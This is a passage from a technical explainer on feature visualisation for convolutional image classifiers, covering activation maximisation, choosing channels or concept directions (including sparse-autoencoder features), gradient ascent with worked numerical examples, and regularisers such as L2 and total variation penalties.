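# Optimising and sampling images to find what convolutional networks detect

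## Images, channels and concepts: what is being searched

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns the pixels of an image into a long series of numbers by applying small filters at every position. Engineers choose how many filters the network has and how they connect. Training on labelled photographs then sets the weights inside each filter. Nobody decides in advance what a filter should detect, so researchers have to find out afterwards. One way is to pick a number inside the network, search for images that make it large, and look at what those images show. Activation maximisation does this by changing an image step by step until the number is as large as possible, and the resulting picture is called a feature visualisation. A related approach, sampling, draws many different images at random, with a preference for those that raise the number.

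### Pixel space

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The space of all possible images of a given size is called pixel space. Changing the red value of one pixel moves the point along one axis, and the points on the straight line between two photographs are blends of the two in varying proportions.

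Image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels. Even in this coarse form, pixel space contains 256^150,528 images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained the network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for this kind of work.

Natural images, meaning photographs of the world and pictures that resemble them, fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. Drawing every number at random produces coloured static, and repeating this for any practical length of time would produce only more static. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so suppose we require each number to be within 64 levels of the number to its left. A slightly blurred photograph can easily meet this loose requirement, but a random image meets it with a probability below 1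 in 10^44,000. Most of the images that do meet it still look like nothing in particular.

Nothing keeps an unrestricted search of pixel space among natural images. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports that a search for high activation alone often ends in high-frequency noise that strongly activates the network but that people cannot interpret. Most practical methods therefore add a regulariser (a penalty or restriction that steers the search away from unwanted images) or an image prior (an assumption about which images are likely).

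### From a filter to a unit

Lecture slides from MIT contain an example small enough to work through by hand. The image is a single row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark. The filter has three weights, −1, 1 and −1. Convolution places the filter over the first three pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats. The results then pass through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

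| Pixels under the filter | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

This filter detects a bright pixel between two dark ones, so only the isolated bright pixel produces a response. The broad bright patch on the left of the image produces none, although it contains more light.

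Each number in the last column is the activation of one unit. A unit is one number that the network computes at one position, and a channel is the set of units that apply the same filter at different positions, so the table shows one channel with eight units.

Real filters work the same way in two dimensions and across colours. Erdem's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights that slides over an image of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers. At each position the network adds up 75 products. Without padding at the edges of the image, the filter fits into 28 positions along each side, which gives a channel of 784 units. A filter always covers the full depth of its input, which is the three colours in the first layer and all the first layer's channels in the second. A second-layer filter can therefore combine, say, a channel for vertical edges with a channel for horizontal ones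 to detect corners. Simonyan and colleagues used a network with 64 filters in its first convolutional layer and 256 in each of the next four. After two further layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before, the network produced a score for each of 1,000 classes of object.

A unit in the example depends on three pixels, and these are its receptive field: the region of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth, because a unit in a later layer depends on several units below, each with a field of its own. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width for a network whose layers follow one another in a single chain:

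r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1), summed over the layers l

Here k_l is the width of the filter in layer l, and s_l is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. Two layers of three-pixel filters with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels. ReLU adds no pixels because it acts on each position separately.

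The formula gives the theoretical receptive field. No change outside it can alter the unit's activation, but the pixels inside it do not all count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within the field follows a Gaussian distribution, and that the region with real influence takes up only a fraction of the field. A pattern that a unit detects may therefore be much smaller than the theoretical field.

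### Activation as a function of the image

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and only the image varies. Any activation is then a function a(x) that assigns one number to each point x in pixel space. The notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network, from raw pixels to class scores, as a single differentiable function. So for almost any image, one can compute how a(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Gradient ascent uses this information to adjust the image and increase the activation.

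For the three-weight filter the function is short enough to write out. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the pixels under it,

a(x) = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest possible activation is 1, and the pattern 0 1 0 reaches it. The other seven pixels of the image can take any value, so a huge number of different images activate this unit as strongly as possible.

The result of a visualisation also always depends on which images the search allows. Without limits there is no maximum, because doubling every pixel value doubles the activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, instead fixed the size of the image, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. They noted that the best pattern for a first-layer unit under that limit is proportional to the filter itself. In the example, this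 is −1 1 −1 divided by √3, which gives an activation of √3 if the size is 1. This differs from 0 1 0, although the unit and weights are the same. No such formula exists for units deeper in the network, so one has to search.

The function a(x) need not come from a single unit. It can be the average over a channel or the score for a class. It can also measure a concept direction, a weighted combination of channels in one layer that stands for a concept. If h₁(x), …, h_C(x) are the activations of the C channels at one position and v₁, …, v_C are the weights, then

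a(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + v_C h_C(x)

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) treat both single channels and combinations of channels as vectors in the space of activations. A single channel is the vector with a weight of 1 for that channel and 0 for every other.

Combinations of units are useful because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns, so no single description fits them. One tool for finding better directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. Each feature's activation is also a function of the image, so the same search applies to it.

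### The task

The task is to find images x for which the activation a(x) is large, and then to infer from them which visible pattern the network detects. The natural standard for "large" is the range of activations that ordinary photographs produce.

The oldest way to do the first part is to run a collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest or lowest activation, called dataset examples. They are real and varied, and they can also show moderate activations, an advantage that Olah and colleagues stress. But they test a(x) only on photographs that someone happened to take, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that any collection may lack many informative images. They also note that the inference can be ambiguous. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit strongly, the picture alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

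Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them, because an optimiser should add a branch to a bird only if the branch raises the activation. The argument is plausible but depends on the restrictions in use. An image prior learned from photographs in which birds sit on branches may well add the branch even if it does not raise the activation. Somebody must also look at the result and name the pattern, and optimisation does not guarantee that the name is right.

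### The difference from heatmaps

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is probably a heatmap, which colours the parts of a photograph that mattered for the network's output. Heatmaps belong to a family of methods called attribution. Olah and colleagues mention that some authors have used "feature visualisation" for attribution too.

Simonyan and colleagues presented both kinds of method in one paper and built them from the same ingredient, the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels. Write S(I) for the score that the network gives a class on image I. To picture the class, they started from an all-zero image and searched for a high value of

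S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises large pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. No photograph enters the search, apart from the average training image that they added to the result at the end. To make a heatmap they took a given photograph I₀ and computed the derivative once, at that point. The brightness of the map at each pixel is the size of the derivative there, taking the largest of the three colours. Near I₀ the score behaves almost like a weighted sum of pixels, and the map displays the sizes of the weights.

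Over the pixels 0 1 0, the three-weight filter has the derivative −1, 1, −1. A heatmap of this kind keeps only the sizes of these values, so it marks all three pixels equally. It shows where the pattern is, but not that the middle pixel should be bright and its neighbours dark. Over the pixels 1 1 1, the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to the pixels make no difference, so the heatmap is blank. A search through pixel space can instead return the pattern itself, but it doesn't show whether any particular photograph contains it.

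The two methods suit different purposes. Simonyan and colleagues turned their heatmaps into outlines of objects and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their system missed the object in 46.4% of test images, with five guesses per image. The winning system missed 29.9%, but it had been trained on marked object positions and theirs had not. A synthesised picture of a class would not help locate an object in a given image, but synthesis is better for studying the network in general, such as finding what one channel responds to across all images.

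### A short history

The idea of describing a detector by the stimulus that excites it most is older than convolutional networks. In 1958 (the date given in *The life of the cortical column*, Haueis 2016), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while projecting small spots onto the retina. *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (Hubel 1981) recalls that one cell barely responded for hours, then went off "like a machine gun" as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, within a narrow range of orientations, and not to the black dot on the slide. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel 1962) reports on 303 cortical cells. For the 233 "simple" ones, they could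 usually predict the best stimulus from a map of excitatory and inhibitory regions, much as one can read it off a first-layer filter. They could not do this for the other 70, and for one of those they found an effective stimulus only by trying many shapes. Their experience also shows that a fixed set of test images can miss what a detector responds to, since with spots alone they would have taken a line detector for an unresponsive cell.

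Artificial networks allow a more systematic search, because the experimenter can compute the derivative. Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009 on two early kinds of deep network, neither convolutional, using handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and natural patches of 12 × 12. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in 2013. The pictures were still hard to read, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several new regularisers to make them clearer. In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's *Inceptionism* started from random noise and produced recognisable bananas by requiring neighbouring pixels to correlate as they do in photographs. Its images of dumbbells included muscular arms, which suggested that the network had learned the two together. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka also amplified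 whatever a whole layer already detected in a photograph, which turned clouds into birds. Google released the code as DeepDream, and it grew into a small art movement, according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018). In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined the existing techniques and published a visualisation of every channel in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

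## Choosing the channel or concept to visualise

A feature visualisation depends first on which activation is maximised. The GoogLeNet gallery in *Feature Visualization* has one entry per channel, but a channel is only one of several possible choices, and sometimes a poor one. In the table below, h_c is the activation of channel c, h is the list of all channel activations at one position, and S_k is the network's score for class k.

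| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the image can show |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | h_c at one position | A pattern that activates the filter at that spot |
| Channel | Mean of h_c over all positions | The same pattern, usually repeated across the image |
| Layer | Sum of h_c² over all positions and channels | Whatever the layer already responds to in the starting image |
| Class score | S_k | Visual evidence for the class |
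| Class probability | P_k, computed from all the scores | Anything that makes the class likelier than its rivals |
| Concept direction | h · v | A pattern that activates a combination of channels |
| Autoencoder feature | f_j(h) | A pattern for one feature that a sparse autoencoder has learned |

### One unit, one channel or a whole layer

Maximising one unit gives a different image from maximising its whole channel, even though all the channel's units share a filter. With the three-weight filter −1, 1, −1 and the row of ten pixels from the previous section, one isolated bright pixel in the right place maximises one unit but gives a mean of only 0.125 over all eight units. Maximising the mean requires as many isolated bright pixels as will fit. The row 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 fully activates four units and gives a mean of 0.5, which is the highest possible because two neighbouring units can never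 be active together.

Patterns repeat in a channel visualisation because the objective averages the channel's activation over all positions, so an image full of eyes doesn't show that the network detects many eyes at once. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective, so the same caution applies to many of the best-known pictures in the field.

DeepDream uses the layer objective, which sums h² over every activation h in the layer. The derivative of h² is 2h, so the search increases the strongest activations fastest. The resulting image gives an impression of the whole layer but doesn't isolate any one thing the layer detects.

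### Class scores before and after softmax

A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

One could maximise either the score S_k or the probability P_k. Suppose there are two classes and both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first score to 4 increases the first probability to 0.88. Lowering the second score to 0 has the same effect, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score for this reason. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less clear.

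Olah and colleagues likewise got better pictures from the score, but they suggest that softmax may be harder to optimise through. The slope of P_k with respect to S_k is P_k(1 − P_k), which is about 0.001 when 1,000 classes are equally likely. The logarithm of the probability has the same maximum but a slope of 1 − P_k, which is nearly 1 in this case. If the small slope were the main problem, the logarithm should work better than the probability, but in their experience it did not. That favours Simonyan and colleagues' explanation, though neither group reports a controlled comparison. With a strong learned image prior, the problem largely disappears and the probability becomes a sensible target.

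### A channel for faces and cars

Channel 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Feature Visualization* shows this by optimising several images at once with an extra term that pushes them apart, which produces cats, foxes and cars. Anyone who had seen only a cat image might have called the channel a cat detector, and making the image sharper would not have corrected the mistake, because the channel responds to more than one kind of object.

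A single channel often matches many concepts. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi studied AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, using photographs labelled with 1,189 concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each concept, they found the channel that recognised it best. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were best for at least 30 concepts each, compared with an average of 18.6 per channel.

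Such counts need care because several labels can share one pattern. Channel 66 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to sheep, horses and cows, but it seems to detect the torso of a grazing animal, so an image of a torso would describe it well. Channel 55 is a better example of a polysemantic channel because it responds to faces and car bodies, which have no obvious pattern in common.

### Superposition

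The leading hypothesis for why training produces a channel like this is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own direction across several channels.

Suppose a layer has two channels and the network has to keep track of cat faces, car bodies and grass. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. Before ReLU, when activations can still be negative, the layer could represent the three patterns like this:

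- cat face: (0.87, 0.5)
- car body: (−0.87, 0.5)
- grass: (0, −1)

The second channel has an activation of 0.5 for a cat face and 0.5 for a car body. An image with both has an activation of 1, so maximising this channel would produce a cat face together with a car. The dot product with the cat direction separates these patterns, because it is 1 for a cat face and −0.5 for a car body or grass.

Patterns that share channels in this way interfere with each other. If a cat and a car appear together, the dot product with the cat direction falls from 1 to 0.5. If all three patterns appear, the activations add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty image. The arrangement works only when the patterns seldom occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states more generally that features must be active rarely enough for superposition to arise.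 A layer with hundreds of channels has room for far more patterns, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of channels.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) presents it as one. Single channels can be useful even if it is true. *Feature Visualization* reports that random combinations of channels often look interpretable, but less often than single channels do. Sums of channels can also be meaningful. For example, adding a "black and white" channel to a "mosaic" channel gives a black-and-white mosaic. In 2017, however, Olah and colleagues lacked a way to choose good directions.

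### Directions from labelled examples

One way to choose a direction is to collect pictures of a concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran images of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images through the network and recorded the activations z of one layer. They then trained a linear classifier, fitting weights v and a constant b to make v · z + b positive for the striped images and negative for the others. The vector v, called the concept activation vector, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, so moving along it is the most direct way to cross from "not striped" to "striped". Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

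To visualise the concept, one maximises v · z(x). Kim and colleagues first flatten the layer into a single list, which gives every channel a separate weight at every position. A layer with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels needs 25,088 weights, and v can weight stripes in the top left corner differently from stripes in the centre. When Fong and Vedaldi classified whole images, they first averaged each channel over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.

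A classifier produces a vector for any two sets of images, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images. Each time, they compute the share of images in a class, say zebras, whose zebra score rises when the activations move slightly along the vector. A meaningless vector should raise the score about half the time, so they keep the concept only if the share differs significantly from 0.5. A vector that passes this test has a consistent effect on the class score, but it may still represent something other than the named concept.

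Activation maximisation on the vectors for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that the researchers recognised as the intended concepts. This is a weak check, because they knew in advance which concept to expect. Sorting photographs was more revealing. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. The vector had picked up the suits that appear in photographs of CEOs.

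The comparison images also affect the direction. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues suggest using dotted and meshed textures as the comparison images to isolate what distinguishes stripes from other textures. Maximising the new vector should produce images with less of what the textures share.

Fong and Vedaldi also obtained directions from segmentation, a task in which the network's activations must predict the outline of the concept in each image. They marked the positions where each channel's activation was in its top 0.5%, combined the marks using one weight per channel, and adjusted the weights until the result matched outlines drawn by people. The marks have zero slope almost everywhere, so a gradient search cannot use them, but it can apply the learned weights to the original activations instead.

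Combining channels usually helped. Depending on the layer, the learned weights did at least as well as the best single channel for 76–92% of concepts in segmentation and 85–90% in classification. Many of the failures involved concepts with few examples, where the weights overfitted the training images. Most kinds of concept needed no more than 50 channels for classification, and scenes needed about 15. For segmentation, 16 channels were enough for objects, but colours needed 128.

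Segmentation and classification gave different directions for the same word. With segmentation, the closest directions to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", which look similar to dogs. With classification, they were "muzzle" and "paw", which are parts of a dog. Visualising "the dog direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the method used to learn it is specified.

A concept may also have no single direction. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fitted a separate vector to each image and examined how the vectors were distributed. A network may represent nearby and distant cars differently, and they report that a vector fitted to as few as 50–100 images already averages out the smaller groups within a concept. In one object detector, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks also overlapped. An image optimised for an average "car"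 vector could easily fail to show distant cars.

### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. Its encoder f turns a layer's activations z into a longer list of features, and its decoder g tries to recover z from that list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖z − g(f(z))‖² + λ‖f(z)‖₁

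The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, so increasing λ pushes more of them towards zero.

The search can target either a feature's activation f_j(z), which the encoder computes, or the dot product of z with the feature's direction in the decoder. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) distinguishes the two and uses the word "feature" only for the decoder direction. Many encoders end in a ReLU, so f_j can be exactly zero on a noise image, with no gradient for the search to follow, while the dot product usually still has one.

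In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network that contains the faces-and-cars channel. The autoencoders split some polysemantic channels into features that each responded to something more specific. They also revealed detectors for curves missing from the well-studied family of curve channels, which visualising single channels would not have shown. The faces-and-cars channel, channel 55, is in a later layer that the study did not cover.

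A recent case shows the whole procedure from training to visualisation. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used ResNet-18, another convolutional network, adjusted to classify ten kinds of object. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 numbers that remain after the network averages each channel over the image. For each class he picked the features with the largest average activation. To visualise feature l, he started from random noise and maximised

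φ_l(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where φ_l is the feature's activation. The second term is the same penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, and TV(x) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For one feature, circular shapes appeared first and then the dimpled texture of golf balls. (EnergyDPS, a method described later with the learned image priors, also uses autoencoder features as targets.)

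Flovik's encoder is a single linear layer without a ReLU, so each φ_l is a weighted sum of the 512 averaged channels plus a constant. This makes each φ_l a concept direction that the autoencoder learned without being given the concept. But "golf ball" is also one of the ten classes, so this picture alone doesn't show that the autoencoder found anything the class score doesn't already capture.

Better evidence comes from a "tower" feature that responded to churches and to older, column-shaped petrol pumps. When Flovik weakened its influence on the output, the network became worse at recognising petrol pumps, but its performance on churches hardly changed. No class score corresponds to this feature. He also found that training runs can produce different sets of features, so an image of one feature depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. With 100 classes instead of ten, the classes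 shared more of their features.

### Large activation or matching direction

For a direction v, one can maximise the dot product h · v, which measures how far the activations h extend along v, or the cosine similarity h · v / (‖h‖‖v‖), which measures only how closely the directions of h and v agree.

Let v = (1, 0), and suppose image A produces the activations (3, 4) and image B produces (2, 0). The dot product with v is 3 for A and 2 for B. Since (3, 4) has length 5, the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 for A, while it is 1 for B. A therefore scores higher by dot product, and B by cosine.

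Image A activates the target more strongly, but it activates the second channel even more, so it probably contains a second pattern unrelated to v. Image B contains less of the target and nothing else that these two channels detect. But the cosine also gives a score of 1 to activations of (0.01, 0), where the network barely responds.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses a compromise, the dot product multiplied by a power of the cosine:

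(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖‖v‖)^n

With n = 0, the formula is the plain dot product, so A scores 3 and B scores 2. With n = 1, A scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and B scores 2 × 1 = 2, so B ranks higher. Larger values of n put more weight on the angle. The formula is meant only for positive values of h · v, so a program has to exclude other cases. With n = 1, for example, the activations (−2, 0) would also score 2 despite pointing the opposite way.

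Activation atlases take their targets from combinations of channels that photographs produce. The reasoning is that single channels are like letters and common combinations are like words. For each of one million photographs, the method records the channel activations at one random position. It arranges these lists of activations on a map with similar ones close together, divides the map into cells, averages the activations in each cell and visualises the average. The drawback is that a combination absent from the sampled photographs cannot appear in the atlas.

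### Two directions for the same concept

The difference between classification and segmentation matters in practice because many directions represent more than the concept they are named after. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet50 with 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained a classifier on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then collected photographs without the object that the classifier had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second classifier to detect those. Although trained without any photographs of the object, the second classifier recognised the object in new photographs with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first. The two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what the first classifier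 had learned was evidently the object's usual surroundings.

Next they compared classifier directions with segmentation directions, which they trained to match the outline of the object. They measured ordinary accuracy, accuracy after replacing the background with a random one, and the share of the positive evidence that fell inside the object. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Direction | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of evidence inside the object |
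|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Classifier, one weight per channel | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Segmentation, one weight per channel | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The classifiers were better on ordinary photographs but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the background changed, while the segmentation directions lost much less. None did well on random backgrounds, though part of the drop may occur because objects pasted into a new scene look artificial. The last column also favours segmentation, because those directions were trained to match the outline. Giving each channel a single weight improved both accuracies for both methods.

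Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used activation maximisation to show part of this difference. They maximised the cosine similarity and compared the images for six concepts. The classifier images of boats contained more water, those of cars more road, and those of horses more grass or hay. For cars, the classifier direction emphasised wheels and the segmentation direction emphasised shiny metal. When they subtracted from the "car" classifier the part it shared with the classifier trained on mistakes, the road and vegetation became much fainter. In this case the road came from the direction itself rather than from a fault in the optimiser, so the label "car" was too narrow.

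Both directions were still related to the concept. Moving the activations along any of the "dog" directions raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

Some differences did not show up in the synthesised images. Directions with one weight per channel mostly gave images similar to those of their counterparts with separate weights for each position, even where the measurements differed. Heatmaps showed that directions for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene, but this was hard to see in the images from activation maximisation. The reliance on the corners was much less common with one weight per channel.

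## Finding one strongly activating image by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent raises the target activation a(x) by changing every pixel a little at a time. Training a network works in much the same way, but changes the weights instead of the pixels.

1. Choose a start image, such as random noise or plain grey.
2. Run a forward pass: put the image through the network and record the activation.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The chain rule, applied backwards from the target layer to the input, gives the rate at which the activation rises with each pixel value.
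4. Update the image by adding a small multiple of the gradient. If the objective includes a penalty, subtract the same multiple of the penalty's gradient.
5. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random, so that the next forward pass uses a different version of it. The simplest programs skip this step.
6. Stop when the activation passes a chosen threshold or after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise go back to step 2.

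With η for the step size and R(x) for the penalty, the update is

x_(t+1) = x_t + η · ∇(a(x_t) − R(x_t))

A filter with the weights w = (−1, 0, 1) is small enough to follow by hand. It detects an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. Let pixel values be relative to mid-grey, so that negative numbers are darker, and leave out the ReLU. The objective is

w·x − 0.5‖x‖²

and its gradient is w − x. With a step size of 0.1, each update gives 0.9x + 0.1w, so the distance between the image and w shrinks by a tenth every time. Starting from zero, the image after t steps is (1 − 0.9^t)w.

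| Steps | Image | Activation w·x | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.10, 0, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (−0.19, 0, 0.19) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 10 | (−0.65, 0, 0.65) | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| 50 | (−0.99, 0, 0.99) | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The activation approaches 2. Without the penalty, it would grow by 0.2 per step forever. With a step size of 1, the image reaches w in one step, while any step size above 2 overshoots by more each time and never settles. No formula gives the right step size for a deep network, so people find it by trial and error.

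The penalty also reduces what remains of the starting image. Suppose the middle pixel starts at 0.5 instead of 0. Its weight is zero, so without a penalty, gradient ascent never changes it. With the penalty, it falls to 0.17 after ten steps. Some of the speckle in an unpenalised image may therefore be left over from the random start.

### Why unrestricted ascent produces fine noise

Steps 1 to 4 alone usually produce unreadable noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, classifies as a bell pepper. According to *Feature Visualization*, longer runs eventually show some of what the channel detects, but the noise still dominates.

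The same thing happens with adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain them with a linear activation w·x. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the best strategy is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the activation then grows by

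ε · m · n

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. Let m be 0.01 and ε be 1/255, which is one level in an ordinary image file. The activation can then grow by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the activation by only about 0.02 if the weights follow a normal distribution around zero. Gradient ascent has roughly 300 times the effect because it chooses each change to increase the activation.

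Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, choosing whichever direction increased the classifier's error. The pattern they added does not look like a 3 or a 7, so even when a model has no hidden layers, the most effective change to an image can be meaningless to a person.

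Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the argument applies to them. A network with ReLUs is made of many linear pieces, and a new piece begins wherever a ReLU switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted these pieces and found more of them in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the network stays linear around an image. But *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that a linear approximation predicts changes in class scores very accurately for small changes to the image. Both can be true, since neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes. Gradient ascent also computes a new gradient at every step, so the approximation only has to hold over one step. The mechanism of many small coordinated changes still applies, although the figure of 5.9 is not a forecast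 for any real network.

The linear argument does not explain why the noise is so fine. Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands this, but they think an important part comes from strides and pooling. Take a filter three pixels wide with weights 1, 1, 1 and a stride of 2, on a row of seven pixels. It covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under the filter twice and the others once, so the gradient of the summed output is

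1 1 2 1 2 1 1

This alternation comes from the spacing of the filter, not from any edge or texture in the image. In two dimensions it becomes a checkerboard, and every further strided layer adds a coarser one. Max pooling has a similar effect because it keeps only the largest activation in each small block and passes the gradient back only to that position. Gradient ascent adds these patterns to the image hundreds of times.

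The noise does raise the activation, so it reflects how the network really behaves. Whether to suppress it depends on the purpose. Someone studying attacks on a classifier should keep it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, argue that people apply these networks to natural images and have comparatively little interest in how they behave on other images. The remedies below all follow from the choice to focus on natural images, and each one also affects how the picture looks.

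### Limiting the pixel values

The worked example and the class images by Simonyan and colleagues both use the L2 penalty, λ‖x‖². It limits the contrast of the image and keeps areas that don't affect the target close to the average colour. But it doesn't discourage fine-grained noise, because shuffling the pixels of a smooth picture into static leaves ‖x‖² unchanged.

Mahendran and Vedaldi use a steeper penalty than L2. They divide the length of each pixel's colour vector by a typical length B, then average the sixth power over the image. A pixel at twice the typical length adds 64 times as much to the penalty as a typical one, compared with 4 times under L2, so the penalty tolerates ordinary contrast but strongly discourages extreme values. They also forbid any length above 2B, but this limit was not enough on its own because many pixels went to it and stayed there.

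### Penalising differences between neighbours

Total variation adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below:

R(x) = λ Σ ((x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²)^(β/2)

This does penalise static, where nearly all neighbours differ. The exponent β determines the kind of smoothness. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise is one sudden jump or four steps of 0.25. With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the penalty for the four steps is only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Setting β to 1 therefore allows sharp edges between flat patches, while setting it to 2 turns edges into gradual slopes.

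When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from a network's activations, β = 1 left isolated spikes. Values of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. The researchers settled on 2 and ran 300 steps. With this setting, the image produced for a channel that detects sharp edges will look softer than the pattern that activates it most.

### Blurring at every step

A program can also blur the image directly before each update. If r is the blur, the rule becomes

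x_(t+1) = r(x_t) + η · ∇a(x_t)

The effect is easiest to see with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, or patterns of regular light and dark stripes. Each wave has a frequency (the number of stripes that fit across the image), a direction, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its stripes). Blurring multiplies each wave's magnitude by a factor b, which is close to 1 for broad stripes and much smaller for fine ones.

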